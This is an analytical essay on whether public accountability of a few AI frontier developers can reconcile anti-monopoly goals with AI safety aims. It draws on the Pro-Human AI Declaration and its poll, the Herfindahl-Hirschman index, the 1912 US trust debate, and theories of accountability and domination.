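# Whether accountability, not the number of firms, can reconcile anti-monopoly and AI safety aims

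## The conflict and the argument meant to resolve it

Anti-monopoly thought and AI safety policy both concern frontier developers, the small group of companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Anti-monopoly is the political and legal tradition against concentrated private economic power. It includes antitrust law, which prohibits agreements, mergers and conduct that restrain competition, but it is also concerned with the political influence of large firms. AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, from criminal misuse to people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. Many people hold both aims, but the two can conflict because several measures that safety advocates favour would probably leave fewer frontier developers.

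According to one response, the reconciling argument, the conflict is only apparent. On this view, a powerful company is a problem because nobody can make it answer for what it does, so a few heavily overseen developers with public-interest duties could meet both anti-monopoly and safety aims. The argument centers on accountability, which means that a power-holder must explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences.

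### How safety measures can reduce the number of developers

A licence requirement for training frontier models is an entry restriction, a rule that limits who may build them. A government could cap the number of licences, but even without a cap, the conditions for getting one could limit the number of firms. If a company must prove that it can guard its models against theft, employ a safety staff and carry insurance before it trains anything, a start-up with a good idea and little money may never apply.

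Mandatory testing is a fixed cost, so it burdens smaller developers more. Suppose the tests for one new model cost $20 million. A developer with yearly revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2 per cent of its revenue on the tests, while a developer with yearly revenue of $40 million would spend half.

Limits on publishing model weights particularly affect latecomers. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. When a developer publishes its weights, other companies can build on them without paying for the original training. Safety advocates object that nobody can recall published weights or stop a malicious user from removing the safeguards. But a ban on publishing them would also remove one of the cheapest ways for a new company to approach the frontier.

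An agreement among developers or governments to pause or cap training is easier to negotiate and check when there are few parties. It also has to bind newcomers, who could otherwise overtake the companies inside it, and this tends to preserve the existing ranking of companies. Antitrust law is another difficulty, because it treats agreements between rivals to produce less with suspicion.

None of these effects is inevitable. A legislature can exempt small developers, pay for tests with public money or issue licences to every qualified applicant. The cost of training keeps the field small even without safety rules, and researchers disagree about whether having few developers improves safety.

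### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Both aims appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, works on large-scale risks from technology. In January 2026 it brought about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a closed meeting in New Orleans, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a republished news report. The meeting produced 33 principles under five headings, which Hardin (2026) announced for the Future of Life Institute on 4 March in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*.

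The signatories come from camps that seldom cooperate. They include Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner; Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. The Institute's site lists 904 more individuals and 313 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the safety campaigns ControlAI and Pause AI, and Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group.

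Signatories commit to rather little. In the Future of Life Institute's printed version of the principles, they agree with "the spirit" of the text. Project Liberty Institute, one of the endorsing organisations, noted that "mechanisms for ensuring competitive AI ecosystems will need elaboration" before the principles can become policy. The coalition agreed on competitive AI markets as a goal but left open how to achieve them.

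Three of the principles matter most here. Under the heading "No AI Monopolies", the signatories declare that "AI monopolies that concentrate power, stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship must be avoided." They also call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably. Finally, they want independent overseers with "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override" to review highly autonomous systems that may not be controllable before they are developed.

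The prohibition would stop the largest developer along with the smallest, so it does not in itself favour any company. If the Declaration contains a conflict, it more likely comes from the requirement for review before development. Review takes money and time, and a regulator that can forbid a project in effect decides who may compete at the frontier.

### What the poll asked

The Institute published a survey alongside the Declaration, covering 1,004 likely US voters who answered online on 19 and 20 February 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *New Poll*, 2026). It weighted the sample by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and performance on attention checks, some of which asked about fictional politicians. The margin of error was ±4.7 percentage points.

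In the first of the survey's two formats, respondents chose between opposing statements. Each statement on monopoly combined several claims, according to the full wording in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026). Statement A combined opposition to monopolies and control "in a few hands" with support for broad sharing of benefits and public guidance of major decisions. Statement B combined a prediction that top AI will concentrate, because it needs so much computing power, capital and talent, with opposition to heavy antitrust and forced sharing. Sixty-nine per cent chose A, 16 per cent chose B and 15 per cent were unsure.

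In the second format, respondents rated single principles:

| Principle | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Not sure | Disagree (somewhat or strongly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid AI monopolies | 49% | 20% | 24% | 7% |
| Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | 45% | 24% | 24% | 9% |
| Require pre-development review and independent oversight of highly autonomous AI | 55% | 22% | 20% | 3% |
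| Bar AI companies from undue influence over their own rules | 59% | 13% | 17% | 10% |

Many voters hold both aims. In the sample, 69 per cent agree that AI monopolies must be avoided and 77 per cent agree with independent oversight. These shares add up to 146 per cent, so at least 46 per cent of the sample must agree with both.

The figures are much weaker evidence of which aim voters would give up if they had to choose. No question included the option of a few developers under heavy oversight, so a respondent who would accept that arrangement had to choose between a statement against control in a few hands and a statement against heavy antitrust. The worry that safety rules might entrench large companies appeared only in the case for light regulation. In the pair of statements on AI policy as a whole, the claim that heavy rules "lock in incumbents" was combined with support for fast development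 and narrow liability. Ten per cent chose that statement and 80 per cent chose the opposing one. A voter who wanted strict rules but feared their effect on competition could not express both views. The poll is good evidence that monopoly and unsupervised AI are both unpopular, but it provides almost no evidence for or against the argument that accountability can reconcile the two aims.

### Numbers, lack of control, or both

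Much of the Declaration fits the view that the real complaint is lack of control. Its preamble warns of a path that concentrates "ever more power in unaccountable institutions and their machines", and calls for those who hold technological power to be accountable to human values and needs. Other principles oppose both undue company influence over regulation and exemptions from regulatory oversight. These passages alone could suggest that the signatories would accept a powerful developer if someone could govern it.

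The monopoly principle is harder to read as a demand for accountability. It names three harms, and oversight might cure only one of them, concentrated power. The other two, stifled innovation and endangered entrepreneurship, come from a lack of rivals. Even if a regulator supervised a single developer perfectly, a founder who hoped to train a competing model would still have no market to enter. A rule of equal access would help founders who build products on that developer's model, but not those who want to train a rival to it.

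The principle mentions monopolies and sets no minimum number of firms, so three or four developers might satisfy it literally. The Future of Life Institute's earlier *Our Position on AI* (2024) is harder to reconcile with so few firms, because it opposes "stifling near-monopolies" and favours "many-participant competitive markets". It also endorses licensing, auditing, a pause on frontier experiments and a moratorium of at least 15 years on superintelligence, but does not explain how the frontier would keep many participants under licensing and a pause.

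Campaigners also combine the two complaints. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's president, warned in Hardin's announcement of extraordinary power in the hands of "a handful of billionaires and their machines". The campaign group Ekō repeats the phrase about unaccountable institutions on the petition page *Pro Human Declaration* and adds that AI belongs to everyone, "not just a few billionaires". The Declaration's supporters seem to object both to power being held by so few and to the lack of control over it. The Declaration does not rank these objections. It also says that decisions about AI's role in society need democratic support, a condition any scheme of public control would have to meet, and that a government decree is no better than a corporate one.

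### How economists measure concentration

The number of firms is one part of market structure, a term that covers how many firms supply a market, how large each is, what links them and how easily new ones enter. The usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, captures the first two. To compute it, one squares each firm's percentage share of the market and adds the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

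The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of a more even market, with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, which scores 2,600. Squaring gives large firms disproportionate weight, so the index rises when firms leave and also when the remaining ones become more unequal. A single firm with the whole market scores the maximum, 10,000.

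US antitrust agencies use the index to screen mergers. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the market above that line and raises the index by more than 100 points. A merger between two firms raises the index by twice the product of their shares. In the example above, a merger of the firms with 20 and 10 per cent would add 400 points and bring the total to 3,400, so the agencies would presume it harmful. The agencies adopted this threshold in December 2023, lowering it back to its level before 2010 (Quillian and Nabili, 2025, *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines*). The agencies' leaders under Trump chose to keep these Biden-era guidelines, according to Vedder Price's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines*.

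For any given number of firms, the index is lowest when all have equal shares, and it then equals 10,000 divided by the number of firms. Five equal firms give an index of 2,000, and six give about 1,667. Any market with five or fewer firms is therefore highly concentrated by the official standard, even if their shares are equal. If "a few" developers means five or fewer, anti-monopoly advocates who accept the reconciling argument would have to accept a market that the agencies would class as highly concentrated. Such a market is not illegal in itself. The presumption applies to mergers, so it would not apply to a licensing rule that reduced the number of firms because some gave up.

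The index also doesn't measure oversight. Four developers with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent score 3,000 whether inspectors work in their laboratories or no public body has ever questioned them. The index can also miss ties between firms. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report critical of the industry, names six key players: Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. It says Microsoft backs OpenAI, and Amazon and Google back Anthropic. If the six had equal shares, the index would be about 1,667, just under the line. If an analyst counted Microsoft with OpenAI and Google with Anthropic, it would be about 2,778. The equal shares are hypothetical, and financial backing is weaker than ownership, but the gap shows how much the index depends on a judgement about who controls whom.

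### The reconciling argument in four premises

Few writers set out the reconciling argument in full. Reconstructed from its parts, it has four premises:

1. The anti-monopoly objection is to unaccountable private power.
2. Power is acceptable even in few hands if those who hold it are properly accountable.
3. Safety is better served by few frontier developers than by many.
4. Public institutions can in practice hold a few powerful developers to account.

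Premises 1 and 2 together remove the anti-monopoly objection to having a small number of accountable developers. Premise 3 gives the reason for wanting a small number. Without it the conflict largely disappears, since a country could oversee many developers and satisfy both camps. Premise 4 is needed to show that the arrangement is practical. Someone could accept the other three premises and still oppose the scheme because they think companies of this size will always outmatch their regulators. Critics have a different complaint, that the argument avoids the inconsistency by redefining what anti-monopoly advocates want, which applies mainly to premise 1.

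Georg Riekeles and Max von Thun came close to the argument in a November 2023 commentary for the European Policy Centre, written after the British government's first AI Safety Summit. Von Thun works at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly organisation. They concede that even a competitive market will have a limited number of foundation model providers, because training and running these models takes so many resources. Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which other products are built. Riekeles and von Thun conclude that regulators must impose "unprecedented responsibilities" on the dominant companies. One option is a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in the interests of others. Another is public-utility status, which would require the companies to treat customers fairly and operate safely.

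This covers most of premise 4 and some of premise 2. But Riekeles and von Thun also want competition authorities to investigate deals between large technology companies and AI start-ups, and to break them up where necessary. They reject premise 3 outright, arguing that large technology companies promote, for their own benefit, the idea that exclusive control of AI protects society. They accept that cost limits the number of providers, and propose duties because competition policy alone will not remove the problem.

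Other critics of the industry make smaller parts of the argument. The AI Now Institute asks whether "OpenAI's unaccountable power, linked to Microsoft's monopoly" is good for society. It treats lack of accountability and monopoly as connected faults, so its question only partly supports premise 1. Public Knowledge, a US advocacy group, thinks AI may tip towards monopoly or oligopoly even under pro-competition policies, and sees this as a reason to regulate AI more decisively. It favours a specialist digital regulator and perhaps utility-style rules for cloud computing, the rented computing power that most AI companies depend on.

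Yet Public Knowledge still supports competition. It objects to leaving so much power with four companies "unchecked by the dual accountability mechanisms of government and competition", and argues that even an unsuccessful challenger can make a dominant company pay more attention to its customers. On this view, competition is itself a form of accountability, and a regulator that replaced it would have to supply the pressure that customers exert when they can leave.

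## What anti-monopoly advocates object to

Premise 1 holds that anti-monopoly advocates object to unaccountable private power. Americans argued over much the same issue in the 1912 presidential election. Trusts, groups of formerly competing companies under single control, dominated oil, steel, tobacco and sugar, and all four main candidates agreed that something had to change.

According to Crane (2015), in *All I Really Need to Know About Antitrust I Learned in 1912*, only two of the four candidates in the 1912 US presidential election thought antitrust law was the answer to the trusts. William Howard Taft, the sitting president, relied on the existing law and the courts. Woodrow Wilson, the Democrat who won, wanted to strengthen the law. Eugene Debs, the socialist, would have nationalised the trusts, and Theodore Roosevelt, a former president running for a new party, would have kept them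 under federal supervision. Roosevelt's plan was a form of regulated monopoly, which leaves one or a few firms in place and binds them by public rules instead of breaking them up. The plan is a close precedent for the argument that accountability can reconcile anti-monopoly and AI safety aims, and the plan's opponents explained at length why public control would not satisfy them.

### Roosevelt's case for supervision

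In a speech at Osawatomie, Kansas, in August 1910, which the White House's *From the Archives* (2011) reprints, Roosevelt said that combinations followed from an "imperative economic law" and that attempts to prohibit them had largely failed. He said the way out lay "in completely controlling them in the interest of the public welfare." He wanted more powers for the Bureau of Corporations, a federal agency, and for the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. Companies that controlled necessities such as meat, oil and coal would be supervised in the same way as railways. They would have to open their affairs to the public, and their directors would be personally responsible when a company broke the law.

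In May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil. Roosevelt complained in a private letter, which Crane quotes, that the forty resulting companies would remain "really under the same control". He thought the antitrust suits he had brought as president had succeeded only in teaching industrialists "that they were subject to the law". His view is very close to premise 1, since he wanted the trusts to be accountable to someone and cared little how many there were.

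Roosevelt attached a condition. He told the crowd at Osawatomie that "there can be no effective control of corporations while their political activity remains," and he called for a ban on corporate spending for political purposes.

Charles Van Hise, the president of the University of Wisconsin, also favoured large combinations under public supervision. Four days before the vote, he spoke at an Economic Club of New York meeting titled *The Regulation of Competition Versus The Regulation of Monopoly* (1912). The other main speaker was Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer who had supplied much of Wilson's thinking on trusts and later joined the Supreme Court.

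### Brandeis's reasons

Roosevelt's side of the dispute wanted to regulate monopoly, while Wilson's wanted to regulate competition. Brandeis called this difference "fundamental and irreconcilable" in *The Solution of the Trust Problem*, a 1913 article for *Harper's Weekly*. He described his opponents as people who "do not fear commercial power, however great, if only methods for regulation are provided". He rejected that view, which is a fair summary of premise 2.

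Brandeis claimed that greater efficiency never suppresses competition. In his account, companies suppress it by agreeing to form a monopoly or by using methods designed to crush a rival, such as selling below cost, cutting competitors off from raw materials, spying on them, or running "fake independents" that secretly belong to a trust. If so, monopoly is not inevitable, and the law can prevent it by forbidding these specific methods. Brandeis wanted precise prohibitions, faster courts and a federal board to help enforce them, and he wanted trusts that had already suppressed competition to be dismantled.

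Brandeis's side also rejected supervision as an alternative, believing that nobody had devised, or could devise, a method of regulation that would remove "the menace inherent in private monopoly and overweening financial power". They held that if monopoly ever proved desirable in some industry, the public should own it. This position is close to Debs's and far from a scheme that leaves a few private companies in place.

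Brandeis gave more reasons in January 1915, when he testified to a federal commission on industrial relations (reprinted in Strum 1995, *Brandeis on Democracy*). He argued that bankers who sat on the boards of many large companies could not know enough about any of them to judge well, however good their motives. He also objected that workers could vote in politics but had no vote in the companies that governed their working lives. In a corporation as large as United States Steel, he said, there develops "within the State a state so powerful" that ordinary social and industrial forces cannot cope with it.

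Brandeis meant by that remark that trade unions could not win a strike against an employer with such reserves, not that some firms outgrow any regulator. But he also told the commission that he had "grave doubt" about how much legislation could do for workers unless it limited the size of companies.

He thought a company's size was dangerous even when its owner used it well, and he compared a large company to a truck on a public road. A town may ban trucks above a certain size, even if the driver is skilled and considerate, because other people have to use the road. Towns limit the size of trucks even though drivers already answer to traffic law and the police. The comparison therefore also addresses a supporter of premise 1, who might reply that a considerate driver is only benevolent and that accountability is what's missing.

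Other parts of the testimony support premise 1. Brandeis wanted workers to have "not only a voice but a vote" in running a business, so that employer and employee settled problems together as they came up. He was demanding accountability, though to the workforce rather than to a federal commission. He objected to concentration partly because it let employers refuse workers that vote. He said no one with absolute power could be trusted to give up even part of it.

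### Wilson and the strength of government

Wilson more directly stated the fear that a company could outgrow its regulator. In *The New Freedom*, a 1913 book of his campaign arguments, he called it "almost an open question" whether the US government was strong enough to rule the trusts (chapter *Benevolence, or Justice?*). He argued that supervision would make matters worse, because businessmen would have more reason to capture a government that told them how to run their companies. He observed that George Perkins, who had organised the steel trust, had helped to found Roosevelt's party, and that the steel trust's leaders had proposed the same kind of regulation. Crane thinks the worry was reasonable. Corporate interests shaped much of the proposed legislation for federal control, and J. P. Morgan's bank apparently drafted one of the bills.

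This is an argument against premise 4, the claim that public institutions can hold a few powerful developers to account. It does not affect premise 1.

Wilson had a further objection that would apply even to a commission that worked. "I will not live under a master," he wrote, however benevolent the master might be. Political theorists would call this an objection to domination, which means being subject to a power to interfere that the people it affects do not control. Wilson also had a more practical concern. He wanted every man to have "the same opportunities that everybody else has", including the chance to start a company and take customers from the trusts. A commission that secured fair wages and fair prices would still not give him that chance.

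Wilson objected to trusts, not to large companies as such. In the chapter *Monopoly, or Opportunity?*, he said "I am for big business, and I am against the trusts." In his view, a company that made things better and more cheaply could grow to any size, whereas a trust was an arrangement to get rid of competition. By this test, a frontier developer that reached its position by training better models would be acceptable even if it had only two or three rivals, but a licensing requirement that kept new companies from trying to compete would be much harder to accept. According to Crane, Wilson thought direct federal regulation of corporations would lead to monopolies created by government.

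After the election, Congress passed the Clayton Act and the Federal Trade Commission Act in 1914. These laws made policing competition national policy, but they did not end the argument about regulated monopoly, because even Brandeis and Wilson accepted such monopolies in some industries.

### The exception for gas and railways

Wilson conceded that railways were natural monopolies. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could, often because a second set of tracks or pipes would be wasteful. The Benton Institute's *Brandeis, Competition, and Sectorial Regulation* quotes Brandeis as seeing a "radical difference" between setting rates for transport and similar public services and setting prices in ordinary industry. He supported regulating railways and other public-service companies, but wanted regulation to preserve and create competition where possible.

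He had even designed a scheme for regulating a monopoly. Around 1904, campaigners asked him to investigate the Boston Consolidated Gas Company, which was about to issue worthless stock. Strum recounts that he proposed letting the company raise its dividend by one per cent for every five cents it took off its rates. The Massachusetts legislature adopted the plan, rates fell and sales rose, and it worked well until the inflation of the First World War.

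So the best-known opponent of regulated monopoly thought it could work in the right industry with the right incentives. Whether his exception covers frontier AI depends on why there are so few developers. If the cost of training leaves room for only two or three, frontier AI resembles the gas industry. If a safety licence keeps out companies that could otherwise compete, it looks more like the government-created monopolies that worried Wilson. Both causes could operate at once, and it would be hard to say how much each contributed.

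### A modern anti-monopoly case about AI

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), is the fullest recent statement of the anti-monopoly position on AI. They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and consumer applications. They find that chips and cloud computing are heavily concentrated. In 2023 Nvidia had between 80 and 95 per cent of the market for AI processors, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The model layer also tends toward concentration, because training is expensive, good data is scarce, and an early leader learns from its users' behaviour before any rival can.

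They object to an "unregulated AI oligopoly", a market with a few dominant suppliers and no regulation. They focus on regulation because they do not expect the concentration to go away. They think that in many fields, only one or a few foundation models are likely to emerge for each kind of application. Narechania has argued elsewhere that machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly. If a market cannot support many firms, the realistic choice is whether to regulate the few it has. They write that where one supplier comes to dominate an application, "either competition or regulation is necessary."

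They define anti-monopoly tools as policies that "address the economic, political, and social drawbacks of monopolies and oligopolies". These include antitrust law, public-utility rules, government investment, publicly run services that compete with private ones, and cooperatives owned by their users. Because the definition refers to the drawbacks of concentration and not to concentration itself, a policy can count as anti-monopoly even if it leaves the number of firms unchanged, which is closer to Roosevelt's view than to Brandeis's.

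Anti-monopoly advocates look beyond antitrust law partly because it mostly works after the harm, one case at a time. Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the market may be beyond repair by the time a lawsuit succeeds. The courts have also narrowed antitrust law. A company that accuses a rival of selling below cost to drive it out of business must show that the rival could later recover its losses. In 2009, the Supreme Court held that AT&T had no duty to sell wholesale internet access to its competitors on terms that let them compete.

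They also argue that governing market structure is an "essential complement" to rules on how AI systems behave, for two reasons. First, regulators who know which companies supply which can better see where to act. If bad training data causes biased results, for example, a rule for the companies that process data may do more than a rule for each application. Second, some bad behaviour comes from a lack of rivals. The seller of a dominant cancer-diagnosis program has little reason to make it more accurate if hospitals cannot buy another.

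They use "governing market structure" to include limits on what a company may own and duties to serve customers equally, not only measures that add firms. They also suggest that requiring licences for users of cloud services or models could keep out bad actors, but concede in a footnote that the cost of compliance might raise barriers to entry. They do not resolve this conflict between safety and competition.

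### Which harms oversight could cure

Narechania and Sitaraman list the harms of an unregulated oligopoly in detail, which provides a way to test premise 1. If oversight of the same few firms could cure a harm, the objection is to unaccountable power, but if only more firms could cure it, the objection is partly to concentration itself. They do not sort the harms this way, so the judgements that follow are inferences from their account.

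**Price and quality.** A dominant supplier can charge too much or refuse to sell. Regulators have long experience of setting prices for such companies, so oversight could deal with most of this problem. Quality is harder to regulate. An inspector can enforce a minimum standard, but a company with no rivals has little reason to exceed it. And if an industry depends on one or two models, every application built on them inherits their flaws. A regulator may find some of these flaws, but it cannot give customers a differently built model for comparison.

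**Self-preferencing.** A company that sells access to its model may also sell applications that compete with its customers' products. It can charge its own applications less for access, give them new versions earlier, or copy a customer's idea. More model developers would help only a little if each also sold applications, because each would have the same incentive. A rule requiring equal treatment, or a ban on owning both businesses, addresses the problem directly. Narechania and Sitaraman think a ban is easier to enforce, because a regulator can see who owns a business more easily than it can check whether two customers received the same service.

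**Lock-in.** Cloud customers stay with a supplier they dislike because moving is expensive. Suppliers' systems do not work together, contracts last for years, and some suppliers charge customers to take their data out. Adding suppliers would not lower these costs. Telephone regulators solved part of a similar problem by letting customers keep their numbers when they changed companies. Oversight could also make it easier to switch cloud suppliers, provided that there is at least one other supplier worth moving to.

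**Fragility.** If a whole economy depends on one chip factory or one cloud company, a war, a storm or an employee's mistake can stop thousands of services at once. Inspection makes failures less likely but provides no substitute supplier when one happens. Suppose a single supplier has a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in any year, and strict oversight halves it to 0.5 per cent. With two unsupervised suppliers that each have a 1 per cent chance, the chance that both fail in the same year is only 0.01 per cent if their failures are independent. Often they would not be, since rival developers may rent the same cloud or buy the same chips. Two suppliers are also riskier than one when a single failure is enough to do the damage, as with a dangerous model that escapes control. The chance that at least one of them fails is 1.99 per cent, nearly double the 1 per cent chance for one.

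**Inequality.** A few firms and their shareholders would collect most of the profits, and the countries where those firms are based would gain at the expense of others. Price regulation can limit profits, and taxes can redistribute them, however many firms there are. Having more firms would lower profits through competition and spread ownership somewhat, but founders and investors in ten AI companies could still become very rich. Inequality therefore gives little support to either reading of the anti-monopoly objection.

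Narechania and Sitaraman describe two kinds of political influence. The first is lobbying, and political scientists have found that companies and trade associations have outsized influence on policy. The second is influence over public debate. If most people get their information through a few models, the owners of those models can affect which subjects the public discusses. Oversight doesn't work well against lobbying, because companies also lobby the overseer. Roosevelt's condition that supervision works only if the supervised companies stay out of politics applies here. Having more firms would divide this power, though they could still lobby together. The case for several independent sources is clearer for the second kind of influence, because a regulator with authority over what models tell people would itself have dangerous power over public debate.

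| Harm | Could oversight of the same few firms cure it? | Could more firms cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Price and quality | Price mostly; quality only up to a minimum | Yes, if they really compete |
| Self-preferencing | Yes | Only partly, if each also sells applications |
| Lock-in | Yes, if there is another supplier to move to | Not without rules on switching |
| Fragility | Only partly; it cannot supply a substitute | Yes, if their failures are independent |
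| Inequality | Partly, by limiting profits | Partly |
| Political influence | Weakly, since firms can influence the overseer | Partly; better for variety of information than for lobbying |

The harms oversight handles best are mostly abuses of customers and business partners. It works least well where people need an alternative, or where the companies have power over the regulator. This is a judgement about how each remedy would probably work, and a very strong or very weak regulator would change several of the entries.

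### The Open Markets Institute and the AI Now Institute

Two organisations prominent in the current campaign against concentration in AI want more than supervision. Narechania and Sitaraman cite a November 2023 report by the Open Markets Institute, subtitled *Confronting the Monopoly Threat*, as one of the first attempts by an advocacy group to draw attention to the subject. In the same month, Max von Thun of the Institute and Georg Riekeles wrote a commentary that combines special duties with break-ups, and so borrows from both sides of the 1912 dispute. They accept Roosevelt's point that there will be few providers, but not that supervision makes it unnecessary to reduce the companies' power.

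The AI Now Institute puts more weight on ownership. Its *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* starts with structural separation, a rule that stops one company from owning several stages of a supply chain. Such a rule might keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models, force large technology companies to sell their cloud businesses, or bar chip designers from investing in AI developers. The Institute also wants stricter review of mergers and partnerships, and clear rules, set in advance, against companies favouring their own products.

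None of these proposals sets a minimum number of frontier developers. A ban on cloud companies making models could reduce the number at first, if a company such as Google chose to keep its cloud business and give up its models. The Institute seems less concerned with how many developers there are than with the other businesses they own and the companies that fund them. This position could fit the argument that accountability can reconcile the two aims, but only if the few remaining developers are independent of the large technology companies. Heavy oversight of the present companies would not meet the Institute's demands if their owners and partners stayed the same.

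### How much of the tradition premise 1 describes

Premise 1 describes Roosevelt's position well, and it fits much of Narechania and Sitaraman's. It also has support among historians. In *The Problem of Bigness*, Lamoreaux argues that a policy focused on the conduct of large firms would address many of today's fears about their size without penalising companies whose power comes from innovation. The anti-monopoly tradition was never only about breaking up companies, which weakens the objection that Roosevelt was its opponent. John (2023), in *Reframing the Monopoly Question*, describes a broad programme of reform whose methods ranged from legislation and diplomacy to social pressure.

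The premise that anti-monopoly advocates object to unaccountable power, rather than to the number of firms, is only partly true of Brandeis and Wilson. Both were troubled by power that nobody controlled, and both expected regulators to fail at controlling it. If their doubt about regulators were their only disagreement with Roosevelt, evidence that regulation works could in principle change their minds. Brandeis's experience with Boston gas suggests that such evidence did change his mind about some industries.

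The premise leaves out the value that anti-monopoly advocates placed on having competing firms and on being able to start one. The Declaration raises the same concern when it says entrepreneurship is imperilled, and Narechania and Sitaraman worry that dominant platforms discourage investment in new companies. Relying on a single supplier is also fragile, which is a practical reason to want several even if every one of them behaves well.

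Premise 1 would be more accurate if it said that unaccountable private power is a central anti-monopoly objection, and for some advocates the main one. Premises 1 and 2 would then no longer remove the whole objection to having a few accountable developers. A supporter of the reconciling argument would also have to keep entry open to qualified newcomers, or admit that the scheme sacrifices something anti-monopoly advocates value and argue that safety is worth the loss.

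## When concentrated power counts as accountable

Woodrow Wilson refused to live under a master, however benevolent. His position is a direct objection to premise 2, which holds that power is acceptable even when few people hold it, if they are properly accountable. A supporter of the premise can reply that a company under firm public control is no longer anyone's master. To judge that reply, we need an exact definition of accountability and a way to tell when power over other people is objectionable.

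### What accountability requires

Accountability has so many uses as a word that the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), likened it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed defining it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor answers. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

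Suppose a developer releases a model that failed one of its own safety tests. A regulator orders the company to explain the decision, questions its engineers, finds the explanation inadequate, and can fine the company or suspend the model. This meets Bovens's definition. It would not if the company could ignore the order or if a bad answer could have no consequences. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they can come from someone other than the body that demanded the explanation. An audit office, for example, may expose waste and leave parliament to act. Bovens requires only that a penalty be possible, even if nobody ever imposes one.

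Accountability requires transparency, but transparency alone does not create it. When a developer publishes its test results, anyone can read them, though no particular body has to examine them or has the power to demand a better explanation.

Good intentions also don't make a developer accountable, because it can keep its safety promises for years and remain free to drop them. People often call an organisation accountable when they mean that it behaves responsibly. Bovens's definition is too weak for premise 2 because it allows an actor to impose the obligation on itself, for example through a voluntary audit, which a company could later discontinue.

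Legal liability overlaps with accountability, since a court is one kind of forum. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind, because courts apply detailed standards. But a court can judge a developer only against duties already in law, and usually only after someone sues. If no law sets a standard for releasing a dangerous model, the developer may not have to justify the release to a court.

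Customers who leave a company impose a consequence without getting an explanation. Public Knowledge treats this pressure as a form of accountability, but it falls outside Bovens's narrow sense because a departing customer cannot demand to see the company's records. Such pressure can still have some effect. School inspectors in Britain and the Netherlands publish their reports online. Bovens notes that few parents seem to change schools or complain because of the reports, but head teachers feel a growing obligation to explain themselves in public.

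For Bovens, accountability mostly concerns what an actor has already done, although actors who expect questions may behave better beforehand. Control is broader and includes orders, laws and financial incentives that direct conduct in advance. If a model could cause harm that nobody can undo, a good explanation afterwards is of little use. Any accountability that could support premise 2 would therefore have to include the power to veto a project before it starts, which the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* demands for some systems.

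Large organisations are also hard to hold to account because so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who was responsible. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, or every member, or each person in proportion to what they did. He thinks the last is the fairest, but it requires detailed knowledge of how the organisation works. Fewer developers would give a regulator fewer organisations to learn about, but would not make any of them simpler.

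### The kindly master

Bovens's definition of accountability doesn't explain why accountability should make power acceptable. The philosopher Philip Pettit offers an explanation. In his view, freedom is the absence of domination, and one agent dominates another by having the power to interfere in the other's choices at will. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving someone about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these (Pettit, *Domination and Subordination*, 2026).

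*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit, 2019) argues that a person is free in making a choice only to the extent that no other individual or organised group has an "uncontrolled ability" to interfere in it deliberately. Its central example is a kindly slave master who lets a slave do as he likes. Even if the master never interferes, the slave is not free, because he can do as he likes only while the master remains well disposed. Pettit's more ordinary example is an employer who could dismiss a worker for speaking about politics but chooses not to.

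The word "uncontrolled" in the formula supports premise 2. Simpson (2017) illustrates this in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* with a case based on Pettit's work. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes her promise to return it only on 24 hours' notice. When she withholds the key, she interferes with his choice but does not dominate him, because she is acting on his terms. She would dominate him if she withheld it out of spite, or even because she had decided on her own that drinking was bad for him.

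By this reasoning, a frontier developer with sincere safety commitments but no outside control resembles the kindly master. It could cut off a business that depends on its model or change what the model tells millions of people, and those affected would have to trust it not to. If the public controlled how the developer used those powers, the developer would no longer dominate people. The formula does not depend on the number of developers, so even a single developer would dominate nobody if it were controlled in this way. Having many firms would not by itself prevent domination, since each of forty uncontrolled employers could dominate its own staff.

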